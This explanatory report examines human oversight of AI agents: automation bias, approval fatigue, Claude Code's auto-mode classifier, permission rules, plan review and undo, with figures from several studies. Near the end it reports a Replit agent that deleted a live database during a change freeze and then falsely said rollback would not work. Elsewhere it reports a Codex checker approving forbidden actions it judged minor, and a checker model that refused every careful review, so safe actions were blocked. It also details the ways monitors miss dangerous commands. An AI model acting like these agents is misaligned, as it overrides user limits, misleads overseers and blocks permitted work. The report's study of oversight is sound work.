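The result depends on whose loss goes into the formula. Suppose a careful reader at the hardship desk would detect 80 per cent of errors. With a 5 per cent error rate and a loss of $500 per missed error, reading a proposal is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $500 = $20 to the company and costs $1.

When a wrong plan goes through, the company loses $500, but the employee might face only an awkward conversation with a manager or a slightly worse appraisal, which they would pay perhaps $10 to avoid. Reading the plan is then worth only 0.05 × 0.8 × $10 = $0.40 to them. If they value the effort at $1, or reading puts them that much further behind a daily target, they are better off clicking "approve", and the company loses $19 on average each time they do. Reading would be worthwhile for this employee only if the agent were wrong more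 than one time in eight.

A better agent can remove the company's incentive too. Once the error rate falls below 0.25 per cent, reading every proposal costs the company more than it saves. At 0.1 per cent, for example, reading a proposal saves an average of only 0.001 × 0.8 × $500 = $0.40. The company's calculation may leave out part of the harm, though, such as a family going without food to pay a wrong instalment.

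Errors caused by weak incentives need a different remedy from errors caused by bias. Giving employees more of a stake in the outcome could get them to open the file, but it would help less with an employee who reads the file and still defers to the agent. Skitka's students took part for course credit and had little reason to care about a missed gauge, so indifference may explain some of their errors. It explains less about the pilots, who acted on a single warning when their own standard required more.

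### Trained physicians and wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o along with their usual resources. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

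Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or opposed each one, their choice of the most likely diagnosis, and sensible next steps.

Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for those who received error-free ones, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. They also chose the right diagnosis less often, in 76.1 per cent of cases compared with 90.5 per cent, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the errors did no harm on the other cases, a 14-point average drop would mean a drop of about 28 points on the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician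 reports that only about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted the model, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

The trial is good evidence that bad advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. It doesn't show whether the training helped, because every participant had it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial of one possible remedy in 72 physicians.

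The control group received correct advice, so the 14-point difference combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of correct advice. It doesn't measure how much worse bad advice is than no advice. In an earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, physicians who used only conventional resources had a median score of 74 per cent on a similar rubric. The misled group's score of 73.3 per cent is very close to that, although the two trials had different physicians and reported different kinds of average. The physicians in Pakistan may have done about as well with three bad recommendations and three good ones as they would have done with none.

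*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below its unaided level. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied how people reason when they can consult an AI, and used the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting its output with minimal scrutiny. According to Winsome Marketing's summary of their three experiments, which had 1,372 participants, accuracy was 25 percentage points above the unaided baseline when the AI was right and 15 points below it when the AI was deliberately made to give wrong answers. Participants accepted wrong answers 80 per cent of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*.

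If those gains and losses stayed the same at every level of accuracy, consulting the AI would help on average whenever it was right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. People can therefore follow most of the AI's wrong answers and still benefit from its advice overall. That overall benefit is less reassuring for a company that employs reviewers specifically to catch wrong answers.

### Rejecting good advice

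People can also trust a machine too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described it in 2015, after finding that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster when they saw both make the same mistake. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite effect, algorithm appreciation, in which people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

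*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that human-factors researchers make a similar distinction between misuse of automation, which is over-reliance, and disuse, which false alarms often cause. At the hardship desk, aversion would raise the wrong-override rate. An employee who found one absurd plan in the morning might spend the afternoon rewriting good ones. Because sound plans outnumber wrong ones by 19 to one, even a small rise in that rate can cancel out the benefit of catching errors.

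Physicians have underused language models too. In Goh and colleagues' trial, physicians who could use a model had a median score of 76 per cent, two points higher than those who could not, and the difference was not statistically significant. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured under-reliance and over-reliance on a model in the same people. They asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them a language model's answer with its sources and let them revise. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. However, they failed to adopt the model's answer in 61 of the 171 decisions (36 per cent) where they were wrong at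 first and the model was right. They also gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 decisions (35 per cent) where the model was wrong and they had been right.

The two failures were about equally likely when the opportunity arose, but underuse lost more correct answers because the model was right more often. Sources made physicians more willing to accept both good and bad advice. Physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported the model's wrong one, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no such support.

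Over-reliance seems more common in experiments where researchers plant errors and people have no independent way to find them. When Jones and colleagues compared language models with human advisers, participants followed the advice of the models 83 per cent of the time and that of the human advisers 65 per cent of the time. A record of good advice also increased participants' reliance on the models more than on the human advisers.

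Reliance on language models varies by use, but the conditions of approval work favour over-reliance. The physicians in Chanda's study committed to an answer before seeing the model's, which tends to reduce over-reliance. An employee at the hardship desk sees the agent's plan first, may never form their own, and seldom learns how an approved plan turned out.

Employees may not be able to tell whether an AI's influence is making their decisions better or worse. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so these students could tell that it had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was for the better.

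## Approving single actions

An agent that needs approval usually asks about one action at a time, so a single task can produce dozens of requests. Most of them are sound, and each interrupts the reviewer's other work, which makes this kind of review especially prone to automation bias. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 paused for a person's approval while the agent was working.

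### From proposal to decision

Suppose the hardship agent decides to change the plan on an account to $90 a month for ten months. It proposes the change by naming a tool and filling in the details. The proposal is only text until the harness, the software around the model, carries it out in the billing system. An approval gate makes the harness wait until an employee allows the proposal, refuses it or, in some products, edits it, for example by changing $90 to $60. The harness then makes the change or passes the refusal back, and the agent continues.

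An approval should cover only what the employee saw. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing the actual tool call instead of the agent's description of it, and checking again if the details change after the review. Refusals can be unclear. An employee who refuses a $90 instalment may object to the amount or to giving this customer a payment plan at all, and an agent that receives only a "no" may then propose $85. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting people choose between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach.

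Many products also offer an "always allow" option, which lets later actions of the same kind go ahead without a request. The employee may have meant to allow changes only to plans like this one, but the software records permission to change any plan. Each click expands the agent's permissions, and Wang and colleagues found only two products that offered any way to narrow them again. Salerno and colleagues add that a run of approvals may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

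Products differ in how they involve a person in approving actions. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent released in 2025, had three tiers based on stakes. It asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, worked on sensitive sites such as email only while the user watched, and declined the riskiest tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for companies that build their own agents, has two options based on what the person needs to contribute. With "user confirmation", the person answers yes or no. With "return of control", the person can change the details of the action or add information before it runs. Return of control suits the hardship desk better when an employee knows something that isn't in the file, because the employee can correct a wrong instalment instead of only stopping it.

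OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, instead lets commands run freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and requires approval for commands that would reach outside it. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reported that a sandbox cut approval requests in its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84 per cent.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention as requests pile up. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of requests. This figure is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, because careful users approve sound requests too. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code shows them, which is more informative because it shows that they do object to some requests.

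Many users also choose not to be asked for approval. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let shell commands, which control the computer directly, run without approval. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says 5 per cent allow any shell command, and another 43 per cent have nearly as broad rules, which allow any program written in a language such as Python. At some point, 62 per cent of users had switched off all approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with requests switched off.

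Surveys of programmers are consistent with this. Among 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent that they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent that they approved by default. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was still 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70 per cent against 43 per cent).

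*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had allowed actions to run without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic has since replaced most approval requests in Claude Code with an automated check called auto mode. A second language model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Auto mode became the default on most plans in August 2026 and on every plan from version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

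To justify the change, Anthropic compared the check with human testers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, whatever the tester clicked.

The testers stopped 143 of 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed the same.

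The check blocked 937 commands, including 800 that a tester approved. Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943. Testers stopped about 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed, which suggests that a tired reviewer would catch few of the software's errors.

The exact size of the gap is open to doubt. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when agents work longer without interruption. The testers worked in a test environment where a mistake could not destroy anything of their own, so some may have clicked through requests that they would have read at work. People who click quickly also reach 50 requests sooner, which may explain part of the fall from 17 to 5 per cent.

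People did much better in other experiments. Hossain and colleagues had volunteers judge 12 requests each. When the volunteers saw conventional approval requests, they refused 45 per cent of the unsafe ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who decided on every action themselves blocked 59.6 per cent of the seven. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, 30 of 34 people allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome.

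The most likely explanation for the difference is how rare the bad requests were. Half of Hossain's requests were unsafe and more than a third of Yan's were excessive, and reviewing them was the participants' only job. Anthropic's testers encountered one dangerous command while doing other work. Real approval work is more like Anthropic's test, so 13.6 per cent may be closer to what a company would see, even if its staff care more about the outcome than paid testers do.

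Yan also tested a mixed arrangement, in which a model approved routine actions and sent the rest to a person. This cut the number of requests each person saw from 18 to 10, including all seven excessive actions. People blocked 53.9 per cent of the excessive actions, no better than those who judged all 18 requests. Sending people fewer requests doesn't necessarily make them stricter, though 18 may be too few to tire anyone.

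### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also studied real use of Claude Code in May and June 2026. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. It scored the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

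This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so the mode with the lower percentage could still have serious harm in a larger share of all its sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto-mode sessions. Serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions, making auto mode slightly worse. The real flagging rates may be equal, but without them the published percentages can't show which mode has serious harm more often.

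Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and users who follow that advice will use manual mode more often when a mistake could reach a live database. The grader was also a model, and its errors may differ between the two kinds of session. The result is consistent with auto mode being safer, but doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference.

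In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval requests do not keep people safe. He pointed out that the check still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and asked for more independent confirmation.

### Safe actions blocked by mistake

A check's catch rate means little without the share of safe actions it blocks. Anthropic did not report that share for the testers' sessions, but it did publish it for an earlier version of the check.

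Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that actions which change nothing, such as reading a file, run immediately. So do edits to files inside the project, because the programmer can review and reverse them later. Most other actions go to a second model, which sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's reasoning, so the agent cannot sway it with a persuasive justification. This model first makes a quick decision, leaning towards blocking, and then looks more carefully at anything it blocked. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

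In 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work, this process wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of safe actions, compared with 8.5 per cent for the quick decision alone. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

People block safe actions too. Hossain's volunteers refused 8 per cent of legitimate requests when they saw the conventional version, and Yan's participants stopped about 6 per cent of the actions the task required. Both groups saw many bad requests, so they had good reason to be suspicious.

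An outside test of automated checks gave much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 maintenance tasks, such as clearing out old files. Many requests left unclear which files or jobs the agent could touch. The products' own checks approved between 54 and 93 per cent of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope, and blocked between 10 and 37 per cent of those within it. The benchmark is ambiguous on purpose, so these are not rates for ordinary work, but they show that a check can wrongly approve some actions and wrongly block others when nobody has stated the limits.

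The same study shows how a catch rate can mislead. When the researchers used a stronger Claude model as the checker, missed actions fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But the model had refused to answer every time it was asked for a careful second decision, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer. On another set of tasks, the number of safe actions wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

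Some mistakes happen because the text of a command doesn't reveal its effect. A command to clear out temporary files may delete only those files in one project but delete the source code in another, depending on a script it calls. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system that runs each command in a sandbox, records what changed and has a model decide whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state. It blocked 1.0 per cent of safe tasks and let harm through in 7.8 per cent of matching dangerous ones, while six existing systems each let harm through in at least 35.3 per cent. This works only where the software can contain an action's effects, so it could test a change to a copy of the billing records but could not take back a letter or a payment.

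### What remains for people

Wang and colleagues argue that software cannot replace people in these decisions because a request leaves out much of what the user knows and wants, and no model can supply the missing information. Yang and colleagues provide strong evidence that requests are incomplete in this way. Of the 143 actions that went beyond the permitted scope, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read.

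Someone who knows the rule may still fail to apply it to the fiftieth request of the day. Instead of approving every action, they can write the rule down once. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating the permitted scope, such as only test files that belong to a named person and project, and then had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Agent | Forbidden actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
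|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The sentences helped the agents as well as the checkers. In 384 new runs with the scope written down, no agent proposed a forbidden action. However, the researchers took the sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so the rules were complete and correct, whereas a company that writes its own rules will forget some.

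People also tend to put off decisions when they can set rules in advance. In one arm of Yan's experiment, 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When those requests arrived, they approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with 40 per cent among people who had set no rules. This is partly because the strictest participants had already chosen "never", so they saw fewer requests. Even so, the group with rules blocked only about 40 per cent of excessive actions overall, which after adjustment was 20 percentage points fewer than the people who decided on every request by hand.

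The few "never" rules stopped every action they covered, 31 in all. An absolute prohibition makes sense when an error would be ruinous, because even a check that stops 89 per cent of attempts would let too much harm through. Anthropic has such a category for sending code or passwords to outsiders. The check should never approve these actions, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. In Salerno's survey, 62 per cent of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56 per cent said the same of full control over the computer.

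A prohibition can fail if it is poorly enforced. Yan also built software that used a language model to sort tools into categories, and in a simulation it failed to block 14 per cent of the tools covered by a "never" rule. Withholding the tool or the password is safer, because the agent then cannot use the tool at all.

This leaves reviewers with the high-stakes changes that the organisation does want the agent to propose. Anthropic said auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and when it made auto mode the default, it again advised reviewing such changes personally. Reviewers can follow this advice only if they have time to be careful, which depends on how many other requests they receive.

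### Where to put a gate

Whether an action deserves a gate depends on the harm that would remain if it were wrong. Let *n* be the number of people affected, *L* the loss to each of them, and *u* the share of that loss that the organisation could not repair afterwards. The lasting harm is then *n* × *L* × *u*. If *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *k* the cost of one review, a gate is worth having when

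*p* × *c* × *n* × *L* × *u* > *k* + the expected cost of wrong overrides.

If 5 per cent of actions are wrong and an employee catches 40 per cent of those errors, a $1 review is worth its cost when an error would cause more than $50 of lasting harm. This ignores cases where the employee wrongly overrides a correct action. If an automated check has already removed four-fifths of the errors, the threshold rises to about $250, so better screening leaves fewer actions worth showing to a person.

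The formula treats each gate separately, but every request can weaken the reviewer's attention to the others. Suppose an employee reviews 10 actions a day, each with a 5 per cent chance of causing a $10,000 loss. At a catch rate of 17 per cent, the reviews save $850 a day on average. The company then adds 50 requests a day about trivial actions, where an error costs $20. If this lowers the catch rate to 5 per cent for all requests, as happened late in the testers' sessions, the reviews save only about $250 a day. That is about $600 less than before, not counting the cost of the employee's extra time.

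An agent should not be allowed to take an action it has no permission for just because the stakes are low. In one of Yang's runs with written rules, Codex's checker classed 76 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them, nearly always on the grounds that the effect was small or reversible. A company should therefore decide what the agent may do before deciding which permitted actions need a person's approval.

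For the electricity company, the rule gives a result like this:

| Action | If it is wrong | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Read the customer's account, draft a plan | Nothing has changed yet | Agent |
| Enter a routine plan | One household loses up to $500 | Agent, with an automated check and a random sample for an employee |
| Enter a doubtful plan | One household loses up to $500 | Employee, who can edit the plan |
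| Change the discount table or the lowest instalment | Up to 1,000 households a day pay the wrong amount | Manager, who makes the full decision |
| Cut off a household's supply, delete payment records | Harm that no later correction repairs | Agent has no access |

Routine and doubtful plans have the same stakes and differ only in how often the agent is wrong. In the earlier example, the employee fixed more plans than they spoiled among the 200 doubtful ones, but would have spoiled more than they fixed among the 800 routine ones. Two hundred reviews a day is still a lot for one person, so the company would have reason to divide them among employees.

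Review is worth more when one action affects many plans, as a change to the discount table can. If the change makes 1,000 plans $20 too expensive, the loss is $20,000 a day until someone notices. Even if only one such change in 100 is wrong and the manager catches 40 per cent of errors, a $5 review saves an average of $80 for each day the error would have lasted.

An error can be reversed only if somebody finds it. An employee can correct a payment plan in seconds, but a missing discount may never be noticed. In the formula, *u* for a missing discount is therefore close to 1, even though the billing system has an "undo" button. Telling every customer which discounts the agent considered would lower *u*.

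The rule also fails if the agent can cause a large effect through many small actions. An agent that removed a discount from 1,000 accounts one by one would never trigger the gate on the discount table. Hossain and colleagues describe a related case where a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies individual invoices into a report and later asks to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who sees only that step. IMDA's framework lists unusual behaviour as a reason to require human approval, alongside high stakes, irreversibility and limits that the user has set. The company could apply this by having the harness count the agent's changes and pause the agent when, for example, it has made the same change to 50 accounts in an hour.

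## Reviewing plans, interrupting and undoing

Besides approving an agent's actions one at a time, a person can supervise it by editing its plan before it starts, watching it work and interrupting, or reversing what it did.

### The controls in Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that combines several of these controls. Its agent browses the web, writes code and handles files. In one test task, it had to calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets.

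If a request is unclear, the agent asks a question first. It then shows its plan as a list of steps in plain English. The user can rewrite, add or delete steps, or ask for changes in a message. The agent starts only when the user accepts the plan, and if it later needs a new plan, the user has to approve that as well.

While the agent works, half of the screen lists its steps and the other half shows its browser live. The user can pause the agent, type a correction or take over the browser, for example to enter payment details or solve a CAPTCHA. When users take over, the interface reminds them to tell the agent what they changed.

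The system also requires user approval for irreversible steps. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval and scrolling never does. A click might open a menu or place an order, so a language model decides whether to ask the user.

Twelve people tried the system for an hour each. Six thought they shouldn't have to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, though people did want to approve payments and emails. Four wanted a third option besides yes and no. Four also asked for a way to go back to a completed step, change it and run the task again from there.

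### What a plan reveals

A plan shows what the agent intends to do and in what order. If the plan has no step for finding discounts, an employee at the hardship desk can notice and add one. This could prevent an error that reviewers of finished proposals tend to miss. But the employee can't tell from the plan whether the agent will misread a particular payslip.

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see and 3 per cent of requests for single actions, according to Anthropic. This may show that people pay more attention to plans, which describe the whole task before the work begins. A permission request interrupts the work and may look much like many earlier ones.

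The difference may also be a matter of taste, since a sound plan isn't always what the user wants. Seven of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI edited plans, usually to add their own preferences, and some Claude Code users may reject a plan just to ask for a different approach.

A plan also contains many decisions, so users can reject plans more often than single decisions without looking at each decision more carefully. If a user objects to 3 per cent of decisions, whether alone or in a plan, and these objections are independent, the user would reject a plan with 16 decisions 1 − 0.97<sup>16</sup> = 39 per cent of the time. Neither rejection rate shows how often users catch mistakes, because Anthropic did not report which plans were wrong.

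In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested 248 people on six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote a plan for each task and carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were correct and three had known flaws. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action as the agent worked, some could do both and some could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted each plan.

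In a study by He and colleagues, participants' trust counted as well placed when they trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. The rate was about 50 per cent in all four groups, the same as if they had trusted every plan. For flawed plans alone, it was between 3 and 27 per cent, depending on the task and the group. Participants who edited plans felt less confident in them and found the work more demanding, but were no better at telling good plans from bad ones.

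Editing also made good plans worse. The three correct plans started with the top grade of 5, and their average grades fell to between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing, depending on the task and the group. In the alarm task, the agent got the right result 95 per cent of the time when nobody intervened, but only 75 per cent of the time when people edited the plan and then left the agent to work alone.

Editing the plan helped with the currency task, where the original plan put two transactions into one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it never completed both with that plan. When participants could edit the plan, 10 to 13 per cent got the right result.

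The agent failed even in 235 of the 717 cases where the plan had the top grade, nearly always because it filled in a wrong detail or could not produce a valid action. Letting people correct actions as the agent worked had a steadier effect than letting them edit plans, but it clearly improved results only in the trip task. There, the share of correct results rose from 6 to 23 per cent when people could correct actions but not the plan.

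GPT-3.5 was already an old model in 2025, and a current agent would make fewer of these mistakes. Participants also worked on assigned tasks and had to follow strict rules about a plan's format, so the experiment left out the preferences that people bring to their own tasks. The finding about trust may stay relevant longer, because He et al. think the flawed plans misled people by looking plausible, and newer models probably write even more plausible ones.

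People who know how to do a task have more to contribute. Mozannar and colleagues tested this with a second language model that simulated the user and had access to a person's written solution to each of 162 research questions. With this simulated user, Magentic-UI's success rate rose from 30.3 to 51.9 per cent. However, the simulated user gave the final answer itself in 18 per cent of the tasks, so the gain doesn't come only from better plans. The simulated user also doesn't get tired or bored, as a person might.

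*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 software developers who used coding agents at work. The developers put a lot of effort into plans, partly to have less to check later. They split large jobs into small pieces and sometimes wrote the central lines of code themselves to show the agent what they wanted.

Several developers then assumed the agent had followed the plan. One said, "I just look at the plan". But a plan shows only what the agent intended to do, and the agent studied by He and colleagues went wrong in about a third of the cases where the plan was good. At the hardship desk, an employee who had approved the steps would still need to compare some of the finished payment plans with the files.

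### Watching and interrupting

A user watching an agent can see problems that no plan could show, such as a web page that doesn't load or an assumption the agent makes along the way. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that one user did not live in Washington state. A user who notices a problem like this can stop the agent and correct it.

However, the user has to be looking at the right moment. In Claude Code, half of all turns (the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop) last less than about 45 seconds. A person who glances at the screen once every ten minutes has a 7.5 per cent chance of looking during any particular 45-second turn, and still has to recognise the error.

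Most people don't want to watch an agent continuously. One Magentic-UI user said that this "defeats the whole purpose". People who leave and come back can read the agent's log, but *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that they missed small but important errors.

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also rarely watched their agents, relying instead on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Two said that correcting an agent mid-task was inefficient and unreliable, and one of them usually had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Stopping an agent partway through a task has its own risks. If an employee stops the hardship agent after it has cancelled a customer's old payment plan but before it enters the new one, the customer is left without a plan.

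The interviews took place in July and August 2025. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most of the developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, and people who leave agents running for hours may watch them differently.

### What Claude Code users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on records from Claude Code and from companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models. Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 per cent of sessions ran with every action approved automatically, compared with over 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, while users with around 10 sessions did so in 5 per cent.

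Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The longest 0.1% of turns also grew, from at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

Claude models sorted 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason the work stopped. These were the most common reasons:

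| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
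| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | The user changed the requirements | 5% |

The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Many interruptions by users were unrelated to errors. Experienced users interrupted 9 per cent of turns. If 32 per cent of those interruptions were to supply context or a correction, as for users overall, then experienced users interrupted about 3 per cent of turns for that purpose.

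The study can't show how many errors users missed, because nobody recorded which turns contained errors. A higher interruption rate could mean that users supervise better, or that they give the agent harder tasks and it makes more mistakes. The Decoder, a technology news site, interpreted the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones.

The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out averaged about five a day. New users of Claude Code also had to approve each action unless they changed the settings, which explains part of the rise in automatic approval.

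Among agents that other companies had built, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Long tasks have more steps, so approving each one is less practical. A Claude model made these estimates and sometimes counted human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats them as upper limits. "Involvement" also doesn't mean that anyone checked the action. But a company may have had people review the results later, which Anthropic couldn't have seen.

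Anthropic also estimated that only 0.8 per cent of actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test a result before they release it, so the share may be higher in other work. Even at 0.8 per cent, the hardship agent would take 80 irreversible actions a day if it took ten actions for each of its 1,000 daily requests.

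Anthropic concludes that rules should focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. This fits the evidence on approval fatigue, but the usage data can't show that monitoring works better. Programmers who can run a test also have an easier time checking an agent's work than an employee looking for a missing discount.

### Undo, delay and staging copies

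When an agent's action can be undone, a person can judge its actual result instead of a prediction. Undoing works only if someone notices the error, the earlier state still exists, and restoring it does not destroy anything else.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the agent had received 11 warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and Replit's software had no way to enforce it. The app also used the same database for testing and live data, which SaaStr had not realised.

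The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. It did work, and Lemkin recovered the data. Someone who believed the agent might have given up. People who may need to undo an agent's work should therefore learn how from the product's documentation, and practise before anything goes wrong.

Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and adding a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but noted that a planning mode doesn't enforce a freeze once the agent leaves that mode.

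Undo buttons often restore less than people expect. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, and restoring a live database requires a separate procedure. A rollback also removes every change made after the chosen point, including good ones. If the electricity company discovered a bad payment plan at 3 p.m. and restored its whole billing system to its 9 a.m. state, it would erase the records of six hours of customers' payments. The company should instead record the old terms whenever the agent changes a plan, so that an employee can reverse one plan at a time.

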